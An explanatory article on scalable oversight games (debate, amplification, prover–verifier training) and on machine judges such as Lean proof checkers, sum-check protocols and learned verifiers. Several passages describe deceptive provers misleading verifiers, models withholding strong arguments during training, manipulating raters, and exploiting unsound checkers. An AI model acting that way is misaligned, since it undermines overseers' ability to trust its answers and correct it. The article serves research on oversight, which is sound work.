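# Oversight Games Judged by Machines: Debate, Amplification and Prover–Verifier Training Without a Human Judge

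## What oversight games are and what can replace the human judge

Oversight games are one kind of scalable oversight, the set of methods by which a weaker supervisor oversees an AI system whose work it could not check unaided. In an oversight game, one party, the prover, gives an answer and argues for it. A weaker party that the designers trust, the judge or verifier, accepts or rejects the answer. In many versions, a rival prover looks for flaws. The best-known proposals date from 2018 and have a person as the judge. Other versions use a machine judge: a proof checker, a scoring program, a trained neural network or, so far only in theory, a formal estimator.

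### Why a weak judge needs help

Machine learning needs a training signal, some way to tell how good an output is. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by the source of that signal. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph or say whether a car drives well. But a city's transit system or the security of a large computer network is too complex for anyone to judge a proposal directly, and waiting to see how a transit system turns out takes ten years. Developers then tend to reward a measurable proxy such as user satisfaction, and a system that optimises hard for satisfaction ratings may learn to manipulate the people who give them.

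Even where people could judge, they may cost too much. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, so every passage matters, but paying experts to read an entire contract for each training label is prohibitively expensive.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks that are increasingly hard for people to supervise. People can do some tasks themselves. They can't do others, such as a robot's backflip, but can judge the result. In harder cases, an answer has a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A developer could train a system to point out such flaws, but its objections may also be flawed, so something must object to those, and so on. In debate, two competing systems raise these successive objections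 against each other.

### Debate, amplification and prover–verifier games

The basic debate game has five rules:

1. Both agents see the question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and names the winner.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each maximises its own chance of winning.

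Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side makes a statement that the judge can assess correctly and the other side cannot answer. It follows a single path through the tree of all possible arguments, and an agent that switches to a new line, such as proposing Hawaii, concedes the old one and loses. The path is still informative because two strong opponents chose it, just as an amateur can learn something about which of two Go professionals is better by watching one game.

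All of this depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat whether this is true as an empirical question for each setting. If the claim holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and training two copies of a model against each other might lead them to that strategy.

Iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, has no opponent. A person, H, breaks a hard question into subquestions, copies of the model being trained, X, answer them, and H combines the results. X then learns to give the combined answer directly. At first X answers at random, so H is effectively working alone, and X learns only what H can answer unaided. Once X has learned that, H and several copies of X can answer slightly harder questions, which X learns in turn. To save H's time, a separate model learns to predict how H splits questions and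 combines answers, and it replaces H in generating the training data.

To compare two transit designs, H might ask how useful each one is, what it costs and what could go wrong, and then split those questions further. To merge the answers, H has to make value judgments, such as which risks are acceptable. These judgments supply the training goal, since no outside score defines a good answer. Anyone who replaces H with a program has to put the goal into the program. The method also assumes that H with several copies of X does at least slightly better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues did not test this assumption on people. In their five artificial tasks, such as applying a permutation of 64 items dozens of times over, a hard-coded splitting rule stood in for H. X learned almost as fast as it did from correct answers. It used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the rule, while ordinary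 supervised learning took tens of millions of labelled examples.

Amplification relies on H, or an imitation of H, to find the revealing subquestion, whereas debate relies on an opponent with a strong incentive to find the weak point. Debate can therefore work even where no person would have thought of the right question.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) removes both the rival debater and the human judge. A powerful network, the prover, sends one message to a more limited network, the verifier, which then answers a yes-or-no question. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly and rewards the prover when the verifier answers yes, whether or not yes is correct. With input x, message z, correct answer y and p for the verifier's probabilities, the verifier minimises the average of −log p(y | x, z) and the prover minimises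 the average of −log p(yes | x, z). The prover is therefore trained to help the verifier when the correct answer is yes and to mislead it when the correct answer is no, so the verifier does well only if it relies on messages it can check.

The order of moves matters a lot. Anil and colleagues prove that if the prover fixes its strategy first, it does best by sending messages that carry no information about the answer. If the verifier commits to its strategy first, before the question appears, the stable outcomes of the game are the good ones. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, later showed that this guarantee fails without restrictions on which strategies the players may use.

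In the proposals, a person judges debate and steers amplification, but none of the three papers reports a formal experiment with a human judge. For debate, Irving and colleagues used an image classifier as the judge. It could recognise handwritten digits from six random pixels 59.4% of the time. Two debaters saw the full image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest debater won on 88.9% of images when the liar had to name a false digit in advance and 74.4% when it did not. The debaters knew more than the judge, which is easier to arrange than debaters who reason better. Irving and colleagues also describe AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at Go by playing itself, as a debate with the rules of Go in place of the human judge.

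There are three usual reasons for removing the human judge. Human verdicts are slow and expensive, and people make errors that a strong system could exploit, such as accepting whatever fits their prior beliefs. A third concern is that rewarding a system for convincing people teaches it to model them.

A machine that replaces the human judge does not automatically judge as well, though. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave people and language models debates about unfamiliar technologies and asked them to choose between two statements. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The weaker models showed no comparable gain in most settings. GPT-5.2 went from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. These two models had much less room to improve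 than the people did, and the people's final accuracy was still only 7.6 percentage points above chance. None of the models had been trained as a judge, so the result is evidence against using an off-the-shelf model but has little bearing on a proof checker.

### Completeness and soundness

To do its job, a judge must be complete and sound. In the standard form given by Hammond and Adam-Day, a judge is complete if an honest prover can get it to accept a true claim with probability at least 1 − ε_c. It is sound if it rejects a false claim with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whichever prover it faces. The error rates ε_c and ε_s must sum to less than 1.

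Completeness needs only one prover that succeeds, but soundness must hold against every possible prover, including ones nobody has built yet, so testing alone can never establish it. In debate, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it, soundness requires a false claim to fail only when an honest opponent contests it, but completeness now requires an honest prover with a true claim to win against every possible opponent.

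*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic reward checkers, gives an example of each failure. A checker that compares strings may fail on completeness by rejecting "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". Some language-model judges fail on soundness by approving a response that is just a single colon. The notation problem is common. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of rewritings that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. Soundness failures tend to do more damage in training. On Gupta and Joshi's reading, random errors mostly slow learning, whereas a false acceptance that the model can learn to trigger may stall training or make it collapse.

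A judge can also look perfect and be entirely unsound. In one of the tasks that Anil and colleagues set, the verifier must name the colour of a small plus sign hidden in a 10-by-10 image. It can process only part of the image, so it depends on the prover to tell it where to look. They trained one verifier against a prover that always argued for the same colour, and another with a prover that always wanted the correct answer. Then they froze both verifiers and trained the provers further to win acceptance. Both verifiers still accepted every true claim. The one from the adversarial game also rejected the false claims, and the one trained with a helpful partner rejected none of them. (The paper's tables give this last result as a precision of 0. A verifier that accepts true claims cannot have zero precision, so the word "specificity" in the captions must be the right one.)

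### Four kinds of machine judge

An exact proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of inference. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, a minimal core program called the kernel only checks proofs, so bugs in the tools that help people write proofs do not threaten soundness. However, users can add axioms, and a proof that relies on one is only as trustworthy as the axiom, so Lean tracks the axioms behind each proof for people to audit. The Lean manual also distinguishes honest proof attempts from possibly malicious ones, which may need extra checks, and proofs from an untrusted prover belong in the second group. The kernel also cannot check whether the formal statement captures the intended problem.

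A rule-based verifier is a fixed program that scores an outcome, for example by applying the rules of Go, running a test suite or comparing an answer with an answer key. A learned verifier is a neural network trained to predict whether an answer or argument is correct, and it can process ordinary prose. On one mathematics benchmark in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), however, reports that learned verifiers are more accurate on fixed test sets but easier to game once a model trains against them.

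Some learned verifiers still rely on human judgment indirectly, because they are trained to imitate it. To save human time, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the human judge's verdicts and letting it decide most debates. However, if the judge is biased, a model that imitates the judge well will have the same bias.

The heuristic estimator is the least developed of the four. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes it as a way to formalise reasoning that is sound enough to act on but open to revision. It estimates a quantity by treating its parts as independent until an argument shows a connection. For example, if a circuit outputs 1 only when two signals are both 1, and each signal is 1 half the time, the estimate is one quarter. If someone then shows that the signals are copies of each other, the estimate becomes one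 half. The paper's open problem was whether any estimator can accept all the good arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

| Machine judge | What it reads | What it can decide | Where human judgment may enter |
|---|---|---|---|
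| Exact proof checker | A formal statement and a formal proof | Whether the proof establishes the statement | The specification: the formal statement, its definitions and any added axioms |
| Rule-based verifier | A final game position, a program's behaviour on tests, or a final answer | Whether the outcome satisfies the fixed rule | The specification (rules and tests) and the labels (reference answers) |
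| Learned verifier | A question with an answer or argument, including ordinary prose | How likely the answer is to be correct, with errors in both directions | The labels it trains on, and the pretraining text if it starts as a language model |
| Heuristic estimator | A formally defined quantity and arguments about it | A best estimate, which later arguments may change | The specification: the choice of quantity, and the standard for a valid argument |

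### The order of a builder's choices

The designer of such a scheme has to start with the type of claim to be judged. "This program sorts every list" can become a formal statement, but "This contract protects the tenant" can't until somebody decides what counts as protection. The designer also has to consider how much harm a mistake would do. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer might argue that a debate-trained research assistant is safe. They start by limiting the assistant to work where a few errors do little harm and by excluding questions of value.

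The claim being judged limits which judges can be used. If a strict judge can read the claim, there is little reason to prefer a looser one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* recommends rule-based judges wherever they reject wrong answers and accept right ones.

The judge in turn affects the number of provers. A proof checker can check a whole proof alone, but a judge that can look at only a fragment needs someone to pick it. In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer and takes the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites experiments in which judges did worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The number of provers also depends on whether the judge's verdicts come from an oracle, a source that the players can query but not inspect.

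The judge can stay fixed during training, as the rules of Go do, or learn alongside the provers, in which case it needs labelled examples. Hammond and Adam-Day distinguish training a verifier to be right on average, which is by far the more common aim, from training it to be right even in the worst case, which is the better aim for safety-critical systems.

The final part is checking the result. One check is to freeze the verifier and attack it, as in the plus-sign task. Buhl and colleagues also want evidence that the provers played their best during training, since a model might avoid certain strong arguments so that training does not reinforce them. They admit that nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence of this. A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) note in *FindTheFlaws* that most studies score the verdict without checking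 whether the judge found the actual error. The checks also go out of date. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which every protocol succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

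## Using an exact proof checker as the judge

An exact proof checker is the strictest judge a builder can choose, but it works only for claims that someone can state formally. For those claims, it changes the game more than any other machine judge does, because neither the prover's honesty nor a rival's arguments affect the verdict.

### What the kernel checks

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. To derive Q, the prover applies this function to a proof of P. Lean's kernel works out the type of each part from a fixed list of rules. It checks that the function takes a proof of P, that the object supplied is one, and that the result has type Q. The kernel accepts the whole object if every part passes and its type matches the theorem as stated, and rejects it otherwise.

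People, and now language models, usually write short commands that larger programs expand into these objects. Either way, the kernel checks the finished object from scratch. Besides the axioms and the formal statement, the user has to trust the kernel and the computer that runs it. The kernel is small enough that a few experts can read all of it, and other programmers can write a second checker and run the same proof through both. The judge also has to reject any proof that adds unapproved axioms or contains `sorry`, the keyword Lean users write in place of a missing proof.

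The verdict therefore depends only on the text of the proof. A careful mathematician and a model trained to deceive get the same result if they submit the same proof. The kernel also rejects flawed proofs from honest authors. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a theoretical paper on debate, thanks Lean in its acknowledgments for not accepting the second author's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof. A project on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, relies on the same property to accept work from strangers. By its own count, it collected 2,349 verified proofs in less than two weeks from eight people and an unknown number of AI agents.

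Even with an exact proof checker, a deceptive prover can choose a misleading theorem to prove or withhold a proof it has found.

### Why debate turns into proof search

Suppose Alice makes a formal claim C and Bob denies it. The judge accepts C if it receives a valid proof of C, and rejects C if it receives a valid proof of not-C. The debate then collapses in four steps:

1. A message that is not a valid proof cannot change the verdict. Bob may call Alice's argument implausible or point out her past mistakes, but the judge has no rule that uses such remarks.
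2. If the logic is consistent, C and not-C cannot both have proofs. Once Alice has a proof, Bob has no winning message, however clever he is.
3. Neither player gains by predicting what the other will say. Alice's best plan is to search for a proof of C, and Bob's is to search for a proof of not-C.
4. The first to find a proof wins. The debate has become two separate searches, and a single system could run both.

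If neither player finds a proof, the judge needs a default rule. It can reject C, but then Bob wins by doing nothing and Alice could just as well play alone. It can accept C, but then Alice wins with any false claim that Bob is too weak to disprove, so soundness again depends on Bob's skill. Or it can leave C undecided, which is safe but gives no training signal on that question. A builder who cares about soundness has to choose a rule that rejects C or leaves it undecided.

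The argument holds only if the judge can check the whole proof. If the proof is too long for that, an opponent who can point to a bad step becomes useful again.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, give an example small enough to work by hand. A prover claims that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, the largest whole number that divides both, is 53. It sends the answer 53 and the identity 212 − 159 = 53. The judge does three calculations:

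- 212 ÷ 53 = 4, with no remainder.
- 159 ÷ 53 = 3, with no remainder.
- 212 − 159 = 53, as the prover claimed.

The two divisions show that 53 is a common divisor of 212 and 159. The subtraction shows that it is the largest, because any number that divides both also divides their difference, which is 53.

In general, the prover sends two whole numbers a and b, called Bézout coefficients, such that a × 212 + b × 159 equals the claimed answer. Every wrong answer fails this test or the divisibility test. The number 1 divides both 212 and 159, but every combination of this form is a multiple of 53, so no coefficients give 1. A prover can write 106 as 2 × 212 − 2 × 159, but 106 does not divide 159. If a rival claims that the answer is 51, the judge divides 212 by 51, gets a remainder of 8 and rejects the claim, whatever else the rival sends.

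With numbers this small, checking the proof takes no less work than computing the greatest common divisor directly. The judge always does two multiplications, one addition and two divisions. Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to compute the divisor, needs only two divisions for 212 and 159. It needs five for 46 and 39, and the number of divisions tends to grow as the inputs get longer.

Unlike Lean, this judge can check only one kind of claim. Users have to trust a few lines of code and Bézout's identity, the theorem that the test relies on.

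### Training a model to prove its answers

A model's average accuracy is little help to someone who needs one particular answer. A model that scores 90% on algebra may still be wrong about the question at hand. Amit and colleagues therefore train what they call self-proving models, which give an answer and then prove it to a fixed judge V. They measure a model by its verifiability:

ver(θ) = the probability that V accepts, when the question comes from a distribution μ and a model with parameters θ supplies both the answer and the proof.

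If V accepts a false answer with probability at most s, a model with verifiability β answers correctly at least β − s of the time. For greatest common divisors, s is zero. This soundness bound depends only on the judge and holds for every question, even if the prover has unlimited computing power and has read the judge's code. A badly trained model may still fail to prove its correct answers, because verifiability depends on the model and holds only on average, but the judge will accept a wrong answer with probability at most s.

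Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. In transcript learning, the model imitates examples that the judge has accepted. This raises the probability that the model reproduces a given proof. That probability is a lower bound on the model's verifiability, because the judge may accept other proofs too (4 × 212 − 5 × 159 also equals 53). The examples can come from an honest prover, if one runs fast enough. Otherwise, a developer can choose a solution first and build a problem to fit it, though the model may then learn quirks of that construction.

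The second method, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, needs no examples. The model writes an answer and a proof, the judge checks them, and training makes every token of an accepted attempt more likely. The judge is an ordinary program, so the trainer can't differentiate its verdict. The trainer can still estimate the direction of improvement:

∇ver(θ) = the average of Acc × Σ ∇ log p(token),

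where Acc is 1 if the judge accepts and 0 if it rejects, and the sum runs over the tokens that the model wrote. Rejected attempts contribute nothing, so a model that never produces an acceptable proof never improves. Amit and colleagues therefore start with transcript learning and switch to reinforcement learning afterwards.

They also prove a convergence result for transcript learning. The number of samples that guarantees an expected verifiability of 1 − ε grows with C²/ε², where C is the number of tokens in the exchange, so halving the length of the messages cuts the number of samples to about a quarter. The theorem assumes that the probability of reproducing the examples is a concave function of the model's parameters, which does not hold for deep networks in general. They leave convergence of the reinforcement learning method to future work.

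They trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters from scratch on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. In a third variant, annotated transcript learning, the training examples also contained intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm. A simple program removed these steps before the judge saw the proof.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof | Correct but unproved |
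|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none | 99.8% |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% | 38.5% |
| Transcript learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% | 20.6% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% | 2.6% |

(The last column is a subtraction. The paper's text gives 79.3% in place of 78.3%.)

Learning to prove answers lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Training on examples annotated with intermediate steps helped far more than reinforcement learning did, and each run took about 75 minutes, while the reinforcement learning run took more than a month on one graphics processor. The models also proved more answers than they could have by repeating the steps in their examples, since some pairs need more steps than the examples contained.

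The experiment shows that a model can learn to produce proofs for one easy task with a ready-made judge. Each new task needs its own judge and, with the current methods, its own model. Many tasks have no such judge. Hammond and Adam-Day give the example of programming tasks that depend partly on ordinary language and unstated knowledge of the world. They assume that it is impractical to specify these tasks formally, which is one reason they train the judge as well.

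Amit and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of their second method. But the reward programs used in this training often just compare answers or run tests, and the soundness guarantee does not apply to a program that nobody has proved sound.

### AI-written formal proofs in late 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI published a model's prose proofs for ten research-level problems, acknowledging in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review. By August it was also publishing formal proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results on long-standing open problems, including new bounds on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. An internal version of its Astra model found the arguments, people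 used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean proof for each result. OpenAI estimates that finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 at its commercial rates. The manuscripts run to 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

Other developers have made fast progress too. Lean's public leaderboard counts how many formal theorems each system can prove. One of the problems is the Liouville–Arnold theorem, a result about mechanical systems. At the start of June 2026, ByteDance's Seed Prover led with 45 problems solved. By early September, Axiom Math's Axiom Prover led with 264. The set of problems may have grown in the meantime, so the two counts aren't directly comparable.

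On 8 September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. If those figures are typical, formalising and verifying a solution adds about a fifth to the time taken to find it.

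The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, after posing about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that roughly 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. That would be about 156 results if each family has one main result. OpenAI plans to add more. For now, anyone who wants to rely on a manuscript has to check in the repository whether it has a formal proof, and of what statement.

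Problems appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the papers that have no Lean proof, which are the majority, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

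Human checking is slow partly because some of the papers are hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. A kernel can check a formal version of a proof even if people find it hard to read.

But a Lean proof of a theorem doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a false argument for the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model silently corrected the mistake, and the kernel accepted the result. Someone who saw only that verdict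 might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes release. In one lemma, the paper bounds m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another, whereas the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, which makes the Lean version weaker. For an estimate involving pressure, both the bound and its proof differ. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the paper needs the same peer review as any other, but they don't claim it is wrong. Hansen himself believes that the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

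How much this matters depends on what the overseer wants. The formal proof is enough to show that the theorem is true, provided the formal statement is right, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma with m + 4 derivatives has no formal guarantee for it.

One remedy is to write the prose and formal versions so that a reader can compare them. *Unit* (2026), a paper on a type checker for the same broad family of logics as Lean, proposes giving each notion and lemma in the text its own named counterpart in the formal proof. This makes gaps easier to find but cannot certify that the two versions match. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation of mathematical prose in general, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

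When no checkable proof is public, the outcome still depends on convincing people. In late October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics. The company has not released the 1,147-page proof. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with it and first wants to be convinced that it is correct.

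### What a second player can still do

When the judge is a proof checker, a second model can save the first from searching for a proof that does not exist, though it cannot get a valid proof rejected. Take the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. It holds for the first 40 values, so the first model might spend a long time trying to prove it. The second model can end the search by sending n = 40, which gives 1,681, or 41 × 41. The judge can confirm this with one calculation.

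Many false claims have no counterexample that is so easy to check. The second player then has to prove the negation, which may be as hard as proving any other theorem. One of OpenAI's ten August results disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, which held that certain groups are uniquely determined by algebras built from them. A system that searched only for a proof of the conjecture would have found nothing. One model could search for both proofs and refutations, but a separate player rewarded only for refutations has no reason to neglect them.

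The second player can also object that the formal statement does not mean what the user asked, for instance because the first player has proved an easier theorem under the same name. The kernel cannot check this, so a person or a less exact machine judge has to decide whether the objection is right. Persuasion can then affect the outcome again, but only in disputes over the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

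Models can already help raise such objections. Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that they suspected a mistranslation in the Navier–Stokes lemma, and in under four minutes it pointed to the extra derivative and the relevant lines of code. They then traced the discrepancy through the code themselves. Because they had told the model which lemma to check and what they suspected, this is weak evidence that a model would find such a mismatch unprompted in a long formal development.

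### True claims that nobody can prove

Because the judge is this strict, it never accepts a true claim unless somebody finds a proof. Some claims have no proof. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and with axioms that a program can recognise, leaves some statements with neither a proof nor a disproof. In practice, a more common obstacle is that a proof exists but is too long or too hard to find. Other proofs exist only in prose. A builder who required a Lean proof for every result would currently reject about 58% of the main results in OpenAI's October release, even though Sutherland expects most of the release to hold up.

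The loss can be large even on easy tasks. After plain transcript learning, the model that Amit and colleagues trained gave the correct greatest common divisor for nearly all pairs of numbers, but the judge would have rejected more than a third of its answers. Those answers were correct and had short proofs, which the model failed to produce.

This also affects what a model learns. If training rewards only accepted proofs, a model that may choose its own claims has an incentive to choose ones it can prove, which may not be the ones its overseers most need settled. Many of the claims overseers need settled, such as whether a system will behave well in unfamiliar situations, have no agreed formal statement. Because the judge rejects both false claims and unproved true ones, a rejection is only weak evidence that a claim is false. A builder should record rejected claims as undecided, separately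 from those that a second player has refuted.

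## Deciding whether one prover is enough or two must compete

A proof checker needs only one prover because it can read the whole proof. With a longer computation, the judge can read only a small part, and the number of provers needed depends on whether anyone can read the judge's code. If the code is readable, the judge can rewrite the computation as polynomials, and a single untrusted prover is enough for a very wide range of problems. A person has no readable code, so when the computation relies on a person's answers, the general method needs two competing provers.

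### NP, PSPACE and interactive proofs

Complexity theorists group problems by the resources a program needs to solve or check them. They count a judge as fast if its running time grows polynomially with the length of the input, for example with its square. A judge whose running time doubles with each extra symbol is too slow for long inputs.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a fast judge can check a short proof of every "yes". One such question is whether a school can schedule its exams without clashes. The prover sends a timetable and the judge looks for clashes, so one prover and one message are enough. A "no" is harder to prove, because the prover would have to rule out every possible timetable.

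PSPACE is the class of questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game that always ends within 100 moves. A program can play through every possible game one at a time, reusing the same memory, but this may take longer than the age of the universe. Writing out a winning strategy doesn't give a short proof either, because the strategy needs a reply to everything the opponent might do. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most theorists believe it is larger, though nobody has proved this.

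In an interactive proof, the judge can also ask random questions, and the prover may have unlimited computing power. IP is the class of questions that one untrusted prover can settle for a fast judge in this way. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that IP = PSPACE. A single prover can therefore convince a fast judge that the first player wins the board game if that is true, and has almost no chance of doing so if it is false.

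The proof turns logical formulas into arithmetic ones. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The new formula agrees with the old one on 0 and 1, but it also has a value when x is 5 or 12. The judge can use these extra values to test the prover at points that the prover could not predict.

### The sum-check protocol by hand

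The main tool is the sum-check protocol, in which a prover convinces the judge of the sum of a polynomial over all 0/1 inputs. Take f = x₁·x₂ + x₃ over the integers mod 17, where only the remainder after division by 17 counts, so that 22 becomes 5. There are eight inputs, and the prover claims that the values of f add up to 6. The protocol removes one variable per round:

1. The prover leaves x₁ open, sums over x₂ and x₃, and sends the result, 2X + 2. At X = 0 and X = 1 this gives 2 and 4, which add up to 6, as claimed. The judge draws a random number, 5. The prover now has to defend the value of its line at 5, which is 12.
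2. With x₁ = 5, the prover leaves x₂ open, sums over x₃ and sends 10X + 1. The values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 11, which add up to 12. The judge draws 3, and the new claim is 31, or 14 mod 17.
3. With x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 3, the prover sends X + 15. The values are 15 and 16, which add up to 31, or 14. The judge draws 7, and the new claim is 22, or 5.
4. The judge computes f(5, 3, 7) = 5 × 3 + 7 = 22, or 5. This matches, so the judge accepts.

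The judge evaluated f once instead of eight times. With 100 variables there would be about 10³⁰ inputs, and the judge would still need only 100 rounds and one evaluation. But the honest prover may have to compute the whole sum.

Now suppose a dishonest prover claims the sum is 7. The true line, 2X + 2, would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a different one, such as 3X + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 add to 7. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet at X = 0. The judge draws 5, where the false line gives 0 and the true one gives 12. The prover now has to defend the false value 0, so it has to lie again. If it sends 15X + 1 and then 16X + 15, it passes both checks and ends with a claim of 8. The judge computes f(5, 3, 7), gets 5 instead of 8, and rejects.

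This prover's lines all meet the true ones at X = 0, so the lie succeeds only if the judge draws 0 in one of the three rounds. The chance of that is at most 3/17, or about 18%. In general, two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. With n variables, degree at most d in each, and arithmetic mod a prime p, the judge therefore accepts a false claim with probability at most nd/p.

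Replacing the prime 17 with 1,000,000,007 gives a larger field and lowers the error bound to about three in a billion. The judge only has to work with ten-digit numbers instead of two-digit ones. The bound doesn't depend on how powerful or persuasive the prover is, and modelling the judge doesn't help the prover because the challenges are random.

For the board game, the protocol also turns "for every reply" into a product, and it needs extra rounds to keep the degrees low. As before, the judge finishes by evaluating a known formula at a random point.

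### Why the method fails with an oracle

That last step works only if the formula has a value at inputs such as 5 and 3. Suppose part of the computation is an oracle O, such as a lawyer who hears two yes-or-no facts about a lease and decides whether the lease protects the tenant. The lawyer can answer O(0, 1) but not O(5, 3), because 5 and 3 don't describe any lease.

The judge could try to work out a value from the lawyer's real answers. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable agrees with the lawyer on all four possible leases. Its value at (5, 3) is

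8·O(0, 0) − 12·O(0, 1) − 10·O(1, 0) + 15·O(1, 1).

The judge needs all four answers to compute this. With 30 facts instead of two, it would need more than a billion answers, so the protocol saves nothing.

IP = PSPACE does not relativise, meaning that it can fail when all parties are able to query an oracle. In *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (1992), Chang, Chor and colleagues proved that IP and PSPACE differ for almost all oracles, and that for almost all oracles one prover cannot establish some claims of absence. Similarly, suppose a prover claims that none of the million records in an archive mentions a bribe. If one record does, a judge who reads 100 at random has a one in 10,000 chance of finding it, and a prover who wants to hide the record will not help.

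Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that the theorem still holds if someone extends the oracle to also answer questions such as O(5, 3) consistently. A database operator might be able to provide this extension, but a lawyer could not.

In 2025, Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) turned this into a rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety. They argue that people behave like oracles. A developer can ask a person questions but cannot write the person out as a circuit or evaluate that circuit at a non-Boolean input such as 5.

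Irving and Marshall call the rule a heuristic, partly because they have not defined exactly what counts as a non-relativising result. They regard relativising as necessary but not sufficient. They also restrict the rule to messy settings where the verifier is something like a person. They accept other techniques when a stronger verifier is available, and give the self-proving models of Amit and colleagues as an example, so the rule does not apply to a proof checker or to the greatest-common-divisor judge.

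### How a second prover helps, and what it assumes

In the archive, a rival prover solves the problem. If a record mentions a bribe, the rival points to it and the judge reads only that record. If the rival points to nothing, the judge accepts the claim.

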